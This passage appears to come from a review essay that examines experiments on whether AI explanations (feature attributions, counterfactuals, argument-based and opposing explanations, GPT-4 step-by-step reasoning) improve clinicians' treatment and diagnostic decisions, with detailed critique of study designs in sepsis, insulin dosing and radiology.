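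The plan is to use the grounded or preferred extensions of Dung's framework instead of a numerical score, with preferences based on evidence quality. One unanswered contraindication could then defeat a drug, as in the diabetes graph. The project also aims to establish when the system cannot reach an acceptable conclusion, for example because data are missing or the evidence is strongly contradictory. A system that reported this would be more useful to a clinician than one that displayed 0.5. The proposal is mainly theoretical and has no results yet. Language models would still write the arguments, and a checking agent built on a similar model might well miss the same errors.

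## Do explanations improve treatment decisions in experiments?

A good experiment on this question would give clinicians the same recommendations with and without an explanation, include some wrong recommendations, and assess the clinicians' final treatment choices. Few experiments do all of this. *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods in Clinical Decision* (2025) covers 31 evaluations of explanations with clinicians, typically with fewer than 25 participants. Explanations tended to increase trust but also mental effort, and we can't tell from either result whether patients would get better treatment.

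In 2021, Jacobs and colleagues ran an experiment on choosing antidepressants that came close to this design and included some deliberately poor recommendations. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) note in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* that explanations did not protect clinicians from this poor advice, and that wrong advice with an explanation could even make their choices worse.

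One likely reason is that the explanation for a wrong recommendation can be true. A system might recommend bupropion and correctly explain that it suits patients with poor concentration, even though this patient has had seizures, which bupropion can provoke. A clinician who checks the explanation will find no error in it.

### Explained doses in intensive care

Nagendran and colleagues tested whether an explanation changes how far doctors move towards a recommended dose. Their cases concerned sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Blood pressure often falls dangerously low, and doctors raise it with intravenous fluid and vasopressors, drugs that narrow blood vessels. Excess fluid can collect in the lungs, vasopressors can disturb the heart's rhythm, and experts disagree about how much of each to give.

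Eighty-six intensive-care doctors, with a median of 11 years' experience, each prescribed fluid and a vasopressor for 16 written cases. For some cases they saw only the patient's data. For others they also saw what other doctors had prescribed, a recommendation from an AI system called the AI Clinician, or that recommendation with a feature attribution.

| Extra information | Shift in fluid dose (ml per hour) | Shift in vasopressor dose (micrograms per kg per minute) | Time per case (seconds) |
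|---|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 | 0.04 | 83 |
| AI recommendation | 90 | 0.05 | 79 |
| AI recommendation with feature attribution | 85 | 0.05 | 83 |

The shift is the average distance, in either direction, from what doctors prescribed for the same patients without extra information. It would not be exactly zero even if the information had no effect, because two groups of doctors never prescribe identically. The shifts were statistically significant when doctors saw the AI recommendation, with or without the feature attribution, but not when they saw other doctors' doses.

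The feature attribution therefore had no additional influence. Doctors who were shown it took about as long per case as everyone else, so many may have barely looked at it. The researchers suggest other possible reasons: all the doctors who could be persuaded may have been persuaded by the recommendation alone, or doctors may have settled early on a rule of thumb about whether to use the explanations. Some participants also commented that the listed factors did not seem physiologically plausible. This is a problem for designers, because an AI system may be useful precisely when it detects patterns that doctors do not, and a faithful explanation of such a pattern will often look implausible.

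Participants rated the explanations poorly, at about 2 out of 5 on average. Doctors who rated them as more useful did not follow the explained recommendations more closely. Developers therefore can't learn whether an explanation affects what clinicians prescribe by asking them whether they like it.

We also can't tell from the experiment whether the AI system improved prescribing, because nobody defined a correct dose. A large shift in dose, like a high weight of advice, may be good or bad for the patient. The recommendations made doctors' prescriptions more alike when the recommended dose was lower than doctors usually chose, but more varied when it was higher.

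In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) studied how clinicians handled AI treatment recommendations. They rebuilt the AI Clinician and had 24 intensive-care clinicians think aloud while making treatment decisions for four patients from real records, at moments when the system's advice differed from usual practice. Clinicians made the first decision without AI. For the second, they saw a text recommendation, and for the third, a text recommendation with a feature attribution. For the fourth, they saw a text recommendation with a chart that ranked five treatments and showed how often doctors had used each one.

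Clinicians rated the AI as more useful with the feature attribution than with text alone (by 0.83 points on a seven-point scale), and the attribution also raised their confidence more. But their choices hardly changed. They matched the system on both fluid and vasopressors about 42% of the time in every AI condition, compared with 33% when they had not seen its advice, a difference of about two of the 24 decisions in each condition. Everyone saw the conditions in the same order, so the higher ratings may partly reflect growing familiarity with the system.

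Overall agreement rates did not show much of what the clinicians did. Half of them accepted part of a recommendation and changed or postponed the rest, which the researchers call "negotiating". One agreed to start a vasopressor, then noticed that the patient had received no fluid and decided to give some too. Seven clinicians ignored the system throughout, three either accepted a recommendation whole or dismissed it, and two always accepted at least part of it. A researcher who recorded only "followed" or "not followed" would have counted many of the partial acceptances as "not followed".

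The feature attribution in this study also lacked a contrastive explanation, one that shows why one treatment is better than another. The AI Clinician sorts patients into 750 groups and recommends a treatment for each, but the chart explained only why the patient belonged to a group. One clinician couldn't see why a low blood urea nitrogen, a measure related to kidney function, would favour starting fluids over vasopressors, and rejected the advice.

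### Explanations in medical terms

Clinicians may accept advice more when the explanation includes the medical reasoning. *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations reveals effects on clinical decision* (2025) reports a test with 63 surgeons and physicians who had prescribed blood products before surgery. They made decisions on six written cases before and after seeing the system's advice. The advice came alone, with SHAP scores, or with SHAP scores and a clinical explanation. They accepted it more with the clinical explanation than in either other form. Clinicians who accepted more of the advice also tended to report more trust and satisfaction and to find the system more usable.

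The main outcome was acceptance, so the experiment measured persuasion rather than the quality of decisions. Still, the result suggests that Nagendran's doctors might have shifted their decisions further toward the recommendations if the explanation had used medical language instead of a list of scores.

A small study of insulin dosing did compare clinicians' decisions with a standard, the doses recommended by a panel of three specialists. He, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, recruited eight clinicians, four with one to three years' experience and four with somewhat more. Each chose insulin doses for 40 hospital patients with type 2 diabetes, first alone, then with the system's recommended dose, and finally with the dose and an explanation. The rounds were at least a week apart.

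The average distance from the panel's dose was 1.14 units for clinicians on their own, 1.01 with the recommended dose and 0.89 with the explanation as well. The improvement from 1.14 to 0.89 was statistically significant, but it combines the effects of the dose and the explanation. The improvement when the explanation was added, from 1.01 to 0.89, could easily be due to chance, and it is small given that most insulin pens deliver whole units. Every clinician also went through the conditions in the same order, so some of the improvement may have come from having considered the same patients before.

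Confidence rose at each step, from 7.18 out of 10 to 7.79 and then 8.49. Junior and senior clinicians both became more confident, but accuracy clearly improved only among the junior clinicians. For senior clinicians, the system mostly increased confidence in decisions that were about as accurate as before.

The researchers also tried faulty explanations in ten cases. They shuffled the factors and their scores, had experts check that the results made no medical sense, and didn't tell the clinicians that the explanations were faulty. The benefit of the explanations shrank and in some cases reversed, especially for junior clinicians. However, the benefit score combined accuracy with confidence, so a clinician who reasonably became less confident after reading a nonsensical explanation would score worse even if she still chose a good dose.

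The good explanations raise a different problem. The researchers started with a method related to SHAP that also scores pairs of factors, but specialists found many of its results medically wrong. In one case, a patient's insulin before lunch had been cut from 6 units to 3, and his glucose after lunch then rose from 11.7 to 14.8 mmol/L. The explanation listed this combination as a reason for a lower dose, when it should be a reason for a higher one. The researchers therefore constrained the method with medical rules, and it then listed the combination as a reason for a higher dose. Experts judged 74.3% of the items in the final explanations fully correct, up from 52.5%.

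But the constraints changed only the explanation, not the model that predicted the dose. If the model did treat the rise in glucose as a reason to give less insulin, the original explanation revealed a fault in the model that the corrected one hides. The original explanation may instead have been wrong about the model, since these scores are estimates. The experts could not tell which was true, because they checked the explanations against medical knowledge and not against the model's behaviour. Constraints of this kind make an explanation more convincing but may make it less faithful to the model.

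### One recommendation or several options?

Sivaraman and colleagues' sepsis trial, published in October 2026, assessed the quality of physicians' decisions, but it varied the form of the advice rather than the explanation. Its system is simpler than the AI Clinician. For each patient, it finds the 100 most similar cases in past records and groups them by treatment. The 12 possible treatments combine four choices about fluid (none, up to a litre, more than a litre, or a diuretic to remove fluid) with none, one or several vasopressors. The system recommends the treatment with the lowest in-hospital death rate among these similar patients.

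This method has limits. If ten of the 100 patients had a particular treatment, one more death among them would raise its estimated mortality by ten percentage points. Doctors also tend to give several vasopressors to the sickest patients, which can make using several look more dangerous than it is.

The researchers first tested the system on the records of 6,928 patients. They estimated that its recommendations would have led to better outcomes overall than the original clinicians' decisions. Doctors most wanted help with patients who had abnormal results in many organ systems or for whom the system found very different treatments plausible, but the system's estimated advantage was significantly smaller for these patients. In both groups, the clinicians' decisions had better estimated outcomes, though the differences could be due to chance.

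The trial used six cases of this difficult kind. A panel of five intensive-care physicians rated every treatment in advance from 1 (most likely to harm the patient) to 7 (most likely to help), without seeing the system's advice. The researchers called the highest-rated treatments for each patient "optimal". Each patient had one to four optimal treatments out of 14 to 16 choices.

The participants were 228 American critical care physicians, 92% of whom had at least five years' intensive-care experience. Each chose the next four hours of treatment for four to six of the patients, and received no advice on one of them. The researchers randomly assigned each physician one form of advice: a single recommended treatment, two or three options to consider, or one to three options to avoid.

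| Advice | Optimal choices | Optimal choices if physicians had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians who saw one recommendation did significantly better than those who saw options to avoid, but no form of advice differed significantly from no advice. The most important comparison, 56.3% against 47.1%, gave an odds ratio of 1.69 (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.58; p = 0.077 after correction for multiple comparisons). The researchers planned the sample to detect an odds ratio of 1.8 or more, so the trial could easily have missed a benefit of this size. The result is therefore uncertain rather than evidence of no effect.

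The apparent size of the effect also depends on the choice of outcome. The researchers had planned to analyse the full seven-point ratings, but switched to the share of optimal choices because it was easier to interpret. In the original analysis, the effect has the same direction but looks more modest. The odds ratio for one recommendation against no advice was only 1.22, and the advantage of one recommendation over options to avoid was barely significant (p = 0.049).

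Even so, physicians did strikingly well with a single recommendation that was usually poor. Always following it would have given optimal treatment only 31.8% of the time, roughly the rate expected if it was optimal for two of the six patients. If the advantage over unaided physicians is real, this is complementary performance.

The lists seem to have taken up physicians' attention, although the researchers had expected less direct advice to leave physicians more room to reason for themselves, which is also the hope behind evaluative AI. Several physicians who saw options to consider were confused or frustrated when the options contradicted one another. When this list was poor, 17.8% of those who saw it chose one of its treatments, compared with 1.8% of unaided physicians. Twenty-three physicians who saw options to avoid wrote that they would rather know what to do. A good list of options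 to avoid changed little, because few physicians would have chosen those treatments anyway. When the list wrongly included a good treatment, the share of physicians who chose that treatment fell from 15.5% to 4.1%.

These results don't show what an explanation contributes, because every physician who received the single recommendation also received an explanation. This was a note that the recommended treatment had the lowest mortality among treatments given to similar patients, and that the system had compared 100 of them. Of the 158 physicians who wrote comments, 23 asked for a causal explanation of the advice, 13 for references to the literature and 10 for the clinical features that the system had used.

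### How physicians adapted poor advice

To find out how physicians had done better than the advice they received, the researchers placed the treatments on a grid, with fluid on one axis and vasopressors on the other. They called a treatment "adjacent" to the recommended one if it matched on one axis and was one step away on the other. For example, a physician might follow the advice to give no fluid but add one vasopressor where the system recommended none.

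Physicians who saw a recommendation chose the recommended treatment in 26.8% of cases, compared with 8.0% for unaided physicians. The increase was about as large for poor recommendations as for good ones, so physicians over-relied on them to some extent. When the recommendation was good, 21.3% of physicians chose an adjacent treatment, compared with 48.7% of unaided physicians. When it was poor, 38.8% did, compared with 25.5% of unaided physicians. The increase with poor recommendations could, on its own, be due to chance (p = 0.09), but the contrast between good and poor recommendations was clear. When the recommendation was poor, adjacent treatments were optimal far more often than treatments further away.

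Sivaraman and colleagues describe "advice adaptation", in which a physician who disagrees with a recommendation reconsiders the patient and moves her plan towards the recommendation without accepting all of it. Physicians more often kept the system's advice on fluid and changed its advice on vasopressors. Adaptation is more than averaging two opinions, because the physician chooses which parts of the advice to keep.

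The trial can't fully establish this account, because it compared physicians who had advice with others who did not, and did not record each physician's plan before the advice. The results would change in the same directions if physicians simply moved one step towards any recommendation, without judging its quality. With good advice, many would start one step away and move to the recommended treatment, leaving fewer on adjacent ones. With poor advice, most would start further away and end up on an adjacent treatment. Whether such a move helped would depend on where the best treatment happened to be, and six patients are too few to rule out luck.

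An earlier think-aloud study, *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (Sivaraman, Mason and colleagues, 2026), provides better evidence that physicians reconsider. In it, 25 physicians in specialist intensive-care training treated four patients who also appear in the later trial. Each physician treated three of the patients with different AI displays and one without AI. The displays included risk scores, other doctors' choices, unusual features of the patient and direct recommendations.

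Physicians often adapted a recommendation when it was more aggressive than they wanted. For a patient with pneumonia who was already on one vasopressor, a display suggested adding a second. One physician decided to give fluid first and add the drug only if that failed. The system could not have recommended this plan, because none of its 12 treatments was conditional. The later trial offered physicians a few conditional plans. For a woman with a kidney infection and very low blood pressure, physicians with a single recommendation chose the conditional vasopressor plan 24 percentage points more often than unaided physicians.

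Sometimes the advice only brought a treatment to mind. Every display for a patient called Richard mentioned diuretics, and 12 of the 19 physicians who saw one considered giving them, compared with one of the six who had no AI. Nine of the 12 then gave them. The displays had this effect regardless of what else they contained. Similarly, in the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, naming an exercise made people more likely to choose it.

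In other cases, a surprising recommendation led the physician to look for an explanation. One display indicated that patients did best when doctors stopped both fluid and vasopressors. The physician was puzzled, then realised that propofol, a sedative often given to patients on ventilators, could be causing the low blood pressure. The physician gave some fluid anyway but planned to stop treatment if the patient improved. The system had only compared outcomes in similar patients, so the propofol explanation was the physician's own, and it might have been right. But physicians sometimes came up with new justifications for advice that had first surprised them, then followed it, and an observer can't easily tell a useful insight from a rationalisation.

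Rejecting the system's advice could also help a physician reach a firmer diagnosis and a clearer reason for treatment. In one case, the system favoured giving neither fluid nor vasopressors to a woman with liver disease and failing kidneys. One physician disagreed and, in working out why she needed a higher blood pressure, concluded that she probably had hepatorenal syndrome, a form of kidney failure that liver disease can cause.

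The study also compared two displays that resemble explanations. One listed the features that the patient shared most closely with similar patients, much like a feature attribution, and the researchers saw no sign that it influenced anyone. The other listed what was unusual about the patient. For the woman with pneumonia, it showed a history of heart valve disease, although a recent scan had found no current problem. Four of the five physicians who saw this looked for other evidence about her heart, decided that the old problem had resolved, and concluded that she could tolerate more fluid. The display thus helped them reach a treatment decision that the system would have advised against.

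The clinician in the invented diabetes case would have to adapt the recommendation differently, because there is no drug halfway between gliclazide and an SGLT2 inhibitor. She could accept it conditionally, for example by planning to start the SGLT2 inhibitor if the diabetes clinic confirms that the letter about ketoacidosis is not her patient's. A measure that recorded only the drug she prescribed today would miss this.

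### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement arises because the studies measured different outcomes. Clinical explanations increased acceptance of advice about blood products, and feature attributions increased ratings in the 2023 think-aloud study. Neither result conflicts with the finding that explanations did not protect clinicians from wrong antidepressant advice.

The result also depends on the quality of the advice. In the example of 100 decisions, an equally persuasive explanation helped with the better system and did harm with the worse one. The insulin system's doses seem to have been close to the experts', whereas some of the antidepressant advice was deliberately poor. The insulin study tested faulty explanations but did not pair good explanations with wrong doses.

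The content of an explanation probably matters more than its presence. Feature attributions had no visible effect on choices in either the Nagendran experiment or the 2023 think-aloud study. In the 2026 think-aloud study, a list of unusual features changed what physicians looked at because it pointed to something they could investigate. The content also needs to relate to a decision. A flag about an old valve problem leads a doctor to check the heart scan, whereas a score for blood urea nitrogen doesn't suggest any action.

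Clinical experience has a less consistent effect. In the insulin study, junior clinicians gained more from the explanations than senior ones did and were hurt more by faulty ones, which would make sense if they had less knowledge to check them against. But Nagendran and colleagues found no association between clinical experience and how closely doctors followed the AI's doses. The insulin study included only four junior and four senior clinicians, so it is weak evidence that seniority changes the effect of an explanation.

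Information about what other doctors chose had mixed effects too. It did not significantly shift doses in the Nagendran experiment, but in the 2026 think-aloud study several physicians abandoned a plan after learning that hardly anyone had chosen it for similar patients. This may be because most plans look acceptable beside a range of other doctors' doses, whereas physicians are more likely to reconsider an action when told that almost nobody else took it. Some physicians in both think-aloud studies distrusted this information because they thought their own practice was better than average.

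### Expert panels and written cases

In the sepsis trial, a treatment counted as "optimal" if the panel rated no other treatment higher. The panel had to discuss 28 of the 88 combinations of patient and treatment because individual ratings differed by more than three points on the seven-point scale. For some patients, the highest-rated treatment scored only 5, or "somewhat likely to help". Every patient had at least three treatments rated 5 or higher.

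This makes it hard to interpret the finding that unaided physicians chose optimally less than half the time. They picked an average of 7.7 different treatments for each patient, although 78% of participants rated themselves as experts in treating sepsis. Some of their choices were probably poor, but others may have been reasonable under equipoise even though they differed from the panel's favourite. The researchers got similar results when they repeated the analysis with a looser standard that also accepted any treatment rated 6 or higher. This suggests that the finding doesn't depend on the exact cut-off, but five other experts might still have ranked the treatments differently.

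Judging decisions against a single expert dose, as in the insulin study, has a similar problem. If 10 and 12 units would both be safe and the panel chose 10, a clinician who moves from 12 to 10 appears to have improved, though the patient may do equally well on either. A study could instead ask experts for a range of acceptable doses and count only doses outside it as errors. The effects would probably be smaller, but they would better reflect what matters for patients.

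Written cases also leave out much of the information clinicians use to decide. In the 2023 think-aloud study, 11 of the 24 clinicians said they would have examined the patient further, for example by raising the patient's legs to see whether blood pressure responded or by using a bedside ultrasound. One said they would settle a disagreement with the system about fluid this way. In intensive care, clinicians often give a small dose of treatment partly to see how the patient responds before deciding what to do next. Participants who must choose one plan for four hours cannot do this, so the experiment may exaggerate both their uncertainty and the system's influence.

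Whoever writes the test cases decides whether the clinician or the system has more information. In the 2023 study, the researchers included information that could guide treatment in the written summaries only if it was also in the dataset. In the 2026 trial, the researchers added details from the discharge notes, such as physical examinations and scans, which the system had not used. This gave physicians an advantage and may partly explain how they improved on poor recommendations. The same choice would affect the results if the diabetes case were written up for an experiment. Most clinicians would probably do better than the system if the researcher included the letter about ketoacidosis, but if she left it out, those who followed the system would seem to have judged well and those who hesitated would seem to be relying on it too little.

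## Do contrastive and argumentative explanations help physicians more than simpler ones?

The sepsis and insulin experiments mostly tested feature attributions. Few researchers have shown clinicians contrastive or argumentative explanations, and those who did mostly studied diagnosis, which limits how far their results apply to treatment recommendations. When a patient has briefly lost consciousness, ruling out a faint makes a seizure more likely, because something must have caused the blackout. But ruling out gliclazide does not make an SGLT2 inhibitor safer or more effective, and the clinician could also prescribe a different drug or none.

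### Reasons for and against a drug

One of the oldest tests concerned treatment. In *Evaluation of computer support for prescribing (CAPSULE) using simulated cases*, Walton, Gierl and colleagues (1997) asked 42 general practitioners in Oxfordshire to prescribe for 36 simulated patients based on real consultations. CAPSULE produced a list of recommended drugs by weighing the reasons for and against each option. For some patients, the GPs saw only an alphabetical list of drugs. For others, they saw the recommended drugs, either alone or with the reasons available.

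With the alphabetical list, the GPs passed over a cheaper and equally effective drug in a median of 50% of cases. This fell to 36% with the list of preferred drugs and 35% when the reasons were available too. A score for how closely prescriptions matched expert recommendations followed the same pattern, so the list of preferred drugs improved prescribing but adding reasons made almost no further difference.

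The result counts less against arguments than it seems to, because a GP who sees that a cheaper drug is just as good hardly needs an argument to prescribe it. An argument would be more useful to her if the system contradicted a plan she had thought about, as in the invented diabetes case. Neither measure shows whether the reasons helped GPs reject a bad suggestion.

Grando and colleagues (2013) used arguments for a related problem, explaining why a patient had responded unexpectedly to a treatment. They turned argument schemes and critical questions into rules, much as Sassoon and colleagues did for choosing drugs. They then asked clinicians to compare the results with an earlier version that gave less explanation. In some situations the clinicians preferred less explanation, and they preferred text to graphics, according to the summary in Liedeker, Sanchez-Graillet and colleagues (2025),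 *A User Study Evaluating Argumentative Explanations in Diagnostic Decision Support*. These findings concern clinicians' preferences rather than their decisions, but they are a reason not to show clinicians an argument graph just because the software used one.

Xiao, Zhou and Fox (2022), in *Towards a systematic approach for argumentation, recommendation, and explanation*, proposed showing one graph of the arguments and another of how they led to the recommendation. Their prototype covers triple assessment, the usual way of investigating suspected breast cancer in Britain's National Health Service. The researchers compared it with a conventional decision-support system and with clinicians who had no system, on measures that included accuracy, time and confidence. The decisions are about how to investigate a possible cancer, so they are part of diagnosis rather than treatment. Comparing whole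 systems also gives only weak evidence about whether showing the arguments helps, because a difference could come from the advice or the screen design.

### Arguments that physicians would not repeat

Liedeker and colleagues' own study tests generated arguments more directly. It looks at transient loss of consciousness, which has three main causes: epileptic seizures, syncope (fainting because too little blood reaches the brain) and psychogenic non-epileptic seizures, which resemble epileptic ones but have a psychological origin. Patients may have recovered completely by the time they see a doctor, so the diagnosis depends heavily on what they and any witnesses remember. The presence or absence of one symptom isn't enough for a reliable diagnosis.

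Eight physicians from two German epilepsy departments read short reports on ten real patients. For each patient they gave a diagnosis, explained it in their own words and then rated three generated explanations. The predictions came from a Bayesian network, a model that links risk factors, diseases and symptoms through probabilities. Software picked out facts that affected the prediction and inserted them into fixed templates:

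- The attribution argument gives two features of the case and concludes that the patient most likely has the predicted diagnosis.
- The counterfactual argument takes each of the other two diagnoses in turn and gives two features that would have made it the most likely one if they had been different.
- The exclusion argument also takes each of the other two diagnoses in turn, and gives two features that most likely rule it out.

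Of these, the exclusion argument comes closest to answering "why not my diagnosis?", but the physicians rated the attribution argument the most comprehensible and the most plausible. They didn't find any of the arguments very complete, although the counterfactual and exclusion arguments covered all three diagnoses. When asked whether they would use a similar explanation with a colleague, most gave every type low scores.

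The physicians' own explanations often used the patterns they had rated poorly. The most common pattern was describing the case as typical of the diagnosis, followed by ruling out the alternatives and then listing symptoms, which resembles the attribution argument. Many physicians combined patterns, for example by writing that the history was typical and nothing pointed to another diagnosis.

In follow-up interviews, the physicians explained why they would not pass on the generated arguments. They did not know whether to trust the explanations, because they had no information about how reliable these were or how uncertain the prediction was. They also disliked getting the same types of argument for every patient, because they expected an explanation to vary with how complex or ambiguous the case was. Some suggested giving less experienced doctors more detail. The physicians disagreed about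 adding graphics or statistics on similar patients, which some thought would be too much to take in.

The templates may also have used too little evidence. A physician who writes that nothing points to another diagnosis has considered the whole history, whereas the exclusion argument rules out syncope based on two features. Physicians who reason by exclusion every day could still find that argument unconvincing.

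The comparison may also have favoured the attribution argument. If medical experts did not consider one of its two highest-scoring features relevant to the diagnosis, the researchers replaced it with a lower-scoring feature that the experts did consider relevant. They describe this step only for the attribution template. Like the medical constraints in the insulin study, replacing features this way makes an explanation more plausible but less faithful to the model. The other two arguments were also about twice as long, which may have lowered their ratings for comprehensibility.

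A bigger problem is that these physicians had little need for a contrastive explanation. Their average certainty was 4.13 out of 5, and every diagnosis they gave was correct, although two of the ten cases had missing answers. A physician who is sure that her patient had a seizure isn't wondering why it was not a syncope. The exclusion argument might do much better when the system contradicts the physician, but the study could not test this. It also collected ratings rather than revised diagnoses, so we don't know whether any of the arguments would have changed a decision.

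### Adding counterfactuals to feature scores

Lee and Chew did measure decisions in *Understanding the Effect of Counterfactual Explanations on Trust and Reliance on AI*, though these were assessments of a patient's condition rather than choices of treatment. Seven therapists, with about 13 years' experience on average, and ten laypeople watched videos of stroke survivors raising a hand to the mouth as if drinking. They assessed how fully each patient completed the movement and whether the patient compensated with other parts of the body, such as by leaning the trunk.

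Participants first scored each video without the AI system, then saw its score and could revise their own. In one condition, the AI system's score came with a feature attribution, a chart of the three most important measurements for the patient's affected and unaffected sides. The other condition included the same chart and added a counterfactual in words, such as how much smaller two joint movements would have to be for the score to fall from full to limited range of motion. The experiment therefore did not test counterfactuals on their own.

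The abstract reports that counterfactuals reduced over-reliance on wrong scores by 21%, but that figure is the difference in wrong decisions of all kinds (29 out of 136). Laypeople account for 24 of the 29. For the therapists, the difference was only five out of 56, which could easily be due to chance.

The therapists' results look different again when split by whether the AI was right. Each therapist made eight decisions per condition, three with a correct AI score and five with a wrong one.

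| Seven therapists | Decisions per condition | Fewer agreements with the AI when counterfactuals were added |
|---|---|---|
| AI score wrong | 35 | 11 (31%) |
| AI score right | 21 | 6 (29%) |

Therapists who saw counterfactuals agreed with the AI less often, by almost the same proportion whether it was right or wrong. They seem to have become more sceptical in general rather than better at detecting errors. This helped because the researchers had chosen cases in which most of the AI's scores were wrong. If the AI had been right in seven of every eight cases, the same changes in agreement would have meant that the therapists made about 12 fewer correct decisions out of 56. Laypeople did become more selective, agreeing with 28 fewer of 50 wrong scores but only four fewer of 30 right ones.

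The trust ratings are hard to interpret for the same reason. Participants rated their trust in the system at about 74 out of 100 with feature attribution alone and 45 with counterfactuals added. Lee and Chew point out that 45 is closer to the share of correct scores, which was 37.5%. But participants also found the version with counterfactuals less useful and more frustrating, and they might have trusted it less however accurate it was. A second set of cases with mostly correct scores would have shown whether trust fell because participants recognized the system's errors or because they disliked the counterfactuals. Adding counterfactuals also raised the therapists' average time per decision from 49 to 70 seconds.

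*How the different explanation classes impact trust calibration* (Naiseh, Al-Thani and colleagues, 2023) comes closer to treatment decisions. It reports an experiment with 41 medical practitioners who often used decision-support systems. According to Lu's summary of the experiment, *Clinical decision support*, they confirmed or rejected prescriptions in a mock-up of software they knew. The AI recommended accepting or rejecting each prescription, and some of its recommendations were wrong. Participants saw either no explanation or one of four classes of explanation: local (about the specific recommendation), example-based, counterfactual, or global (about the model as a whole).

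Practitioners found two of the four classes of explanation easier to understand than the others, but Naiseh and colleagues also warn that explanations can lead people to rely too much on the AI. Lee and Chew report that clinicians in their experiment understood counterfactuals better when they included graphics, so the text-only version in the stroke study may have been a poor example of the format. *Clinicians' Voice* (2024) reports that practitioners in interviews wanted to know what data the model had learned from and how recent it was. They also worried about extra work and wanted more guidance on interpreting the explanations.

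The experiment relied on participants' own reports of trust, so it is better evidence of what practitioners understood and wanted than of which class of explanation would help them catch a wrong prescription.

### A list of alternatives or one line of reasoning?

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* reports the largest of these tests. In it, 101 American radiologists diagnosed 20 patients from short descriptions and scans, giving their answers in free text. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4. The standard output gave a diagnosis with little or no explanation. The differential diagnosis listed the five most likely conditions in order, each with a short justification. The chain of thought gave step-by-step reasoning towards one diagnosis.

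| | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over working alone (percentage points) | Radiologists' accuracy where GPT-4's correctness did not vary by format |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | – | 77.6% |
| Standard output | 75% | 5.0 (not significant) | 89.6% |
| List of five diagnoses | 65% for the first, 80% for any of the five | 2.5 (not significant) | 95.8% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 | 94.0% |

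Radiologists given step-by-step reasoning did 12.2 percentage points better than those working alone (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2), 7.2 points better than those given standard output, and 9.7 points better than those given the list of alternatives. On these figures, reasoning about one diagnosis is much more useful than listing alternatives.

However, the formats also differed in how often GPT-4 was right. Asking a model to reason step by step can change its answer as well as its explanation. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4 was right on one more case out of 20 than with standard output, and on three more than when it gave a list, counting only the first diagnosis. Radiologists who always copied GPT-4's first answer would have scored 15 percentage points higher with step-by-step reasoning than with the list, which is more than the difference the researchers observed.

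The researchers addressed this with two analyses. The first included only cases where the diagnosis and explanation were equally correct in every format. There, the advantage of step-by-step reasoning disappeared, and the group with the list scored slightly higher. The second was a statistical model that used all the cases and adjusted for correctness, and in it step-by-step reasoning still did better than both other formats. The researchers rightly note that the restricted comparison leaves out cases where AI support made more of a difference, but in those cases the quality of the advice also differed between formats. A cleaner experiment would keep the diagnosis for each patient the same and vary only the text around it.

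The data give only limited support to the researchers' view that step-by-step reasoning let radiologists judge whether a diagnosis was correct. When GPT-4's diagnosis was right, radiologists shown the reasoning followed it 90.8% of the time if the reasoning was also right and 94.0% of the time if the reasoning was wrong. If they had been checking the steps, they should have followed the diagnosis less often when the reasoning was wrong. GPT-4 alone was also more accurate than every group of radiologists, so an explanation could have raised their scores simply by persuading them to follow GPT-4 more often.

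The list does seem to have misled radiologists more often when its first diagnosis was wrong. They still gave that diagnosis in 63% to 80% of cases, compared with about 25% to 31% in the other two groups. The gap may exist partly because the formats were wrong about different patients. The researchers also suggest that a list narrows what people consider, citing work based on Baruch Fischhoff's studies of fault trees, which are diagrams of the possible causes of a failure. People who see a fault tree tend to overlook causes missing from it. A Bristol doctor had the same worry about lists of treatment options.

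This result does not show that contrastive explanation fails, because the list justified each diagnosis separately without stating which finding favoured the first over the second. A radiologist who suspected the second condition would have had to work out the difference herself. Treatment lists can have the same gap. Sivaraman and colleagues found in their 2023 think-aloud study on sepsis that some clinicians liked comparing the outcomes of several possible treatments, but in the later sepsis trial a list of options did no better than a single recommendation.

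### Opposing explanations, as in a court

If a single explanation persuades people too easily, a designer could also present the case for the opposing answer. Fregosi and Cabitza call this "Judicial AI" in *A Frictional Design Approach*. The system explains each of two possible answers without recommending either, and the user decides between them like a judge who has heard both parties. The aim is to prevent automation bias and keep users feeling responsible for their decisions. Judicial AI resembles Miller's evaluative AI, except that the system always argues for both answers instead of waiting for the clinician to choose which to examine.

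Fregosi and Cabitza recognise the main danger: the wrong side may have the more convincing explanation. Courts have the same problem, but there each side has a reason to expose weaknesses in the other's case. Two explanations generated separately may never address each other. For the diabetes graph, the screen would show the arguments for both drugs but omit the attacks between them.

*From Oracular to Judicial* (Cabitza, Famiglini and colleagues, 2025) tested contrastive explanations in the diagnosis of broken vertebrae. Sixteen spine surgeons and radiologists judged 18 difficult X-rays, first alone and then with two activation maps, images that highlight the areas supporting a particular answer. One map supported a fracture and the other no fracture. Overall accuracy rose by 0.24, and experienced participants improved significantly on complex cases (p = 0.045). Less experienced participants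 benefited less, perhaps because weighing two maps took too much mental effort.

Everyone saw the maps when looking at the same X-ray a second time, so the second look may explain part of the gain. The study also had no group that received an ordinary recommendation. It gives some reason to think experienced clinicians can cope without a recommendation, but it does not show that two opposing maps are better than one.

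Producing the opposing map is a technical problem because a model normally gives one answer. *Alternative Strategies to Generate Class Activation Maps Supporting AI-based Advice* compares three methods, one of which uses two networks. The developer tunes one network to miss as few fractures as possible and the other to avoid false alarms, then takes the map supporting a fracture from the first and the map against it from the second. Each map can be faithful to its own network, but the clinician should know that the pair does not show a single model's evidence for and against a fracture.

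*Judicial Protocols in Diagnostic AI*, by Fregosi, Natali and Cabitza, describes a study that does compare opposing explanations with ordinary recommendations. Medical students and clinicians diagnose five patients with a single recommendation, then five with opposing explanations. For some participants one system gives both sides, and for others two systems each defend a diagnosis. The study also measures whether people feel the decision is their own. Data collection was still under way when the researchers described the study. Because everyone gets the single recommendations first, practice or tiredness could look like an effect of the format.

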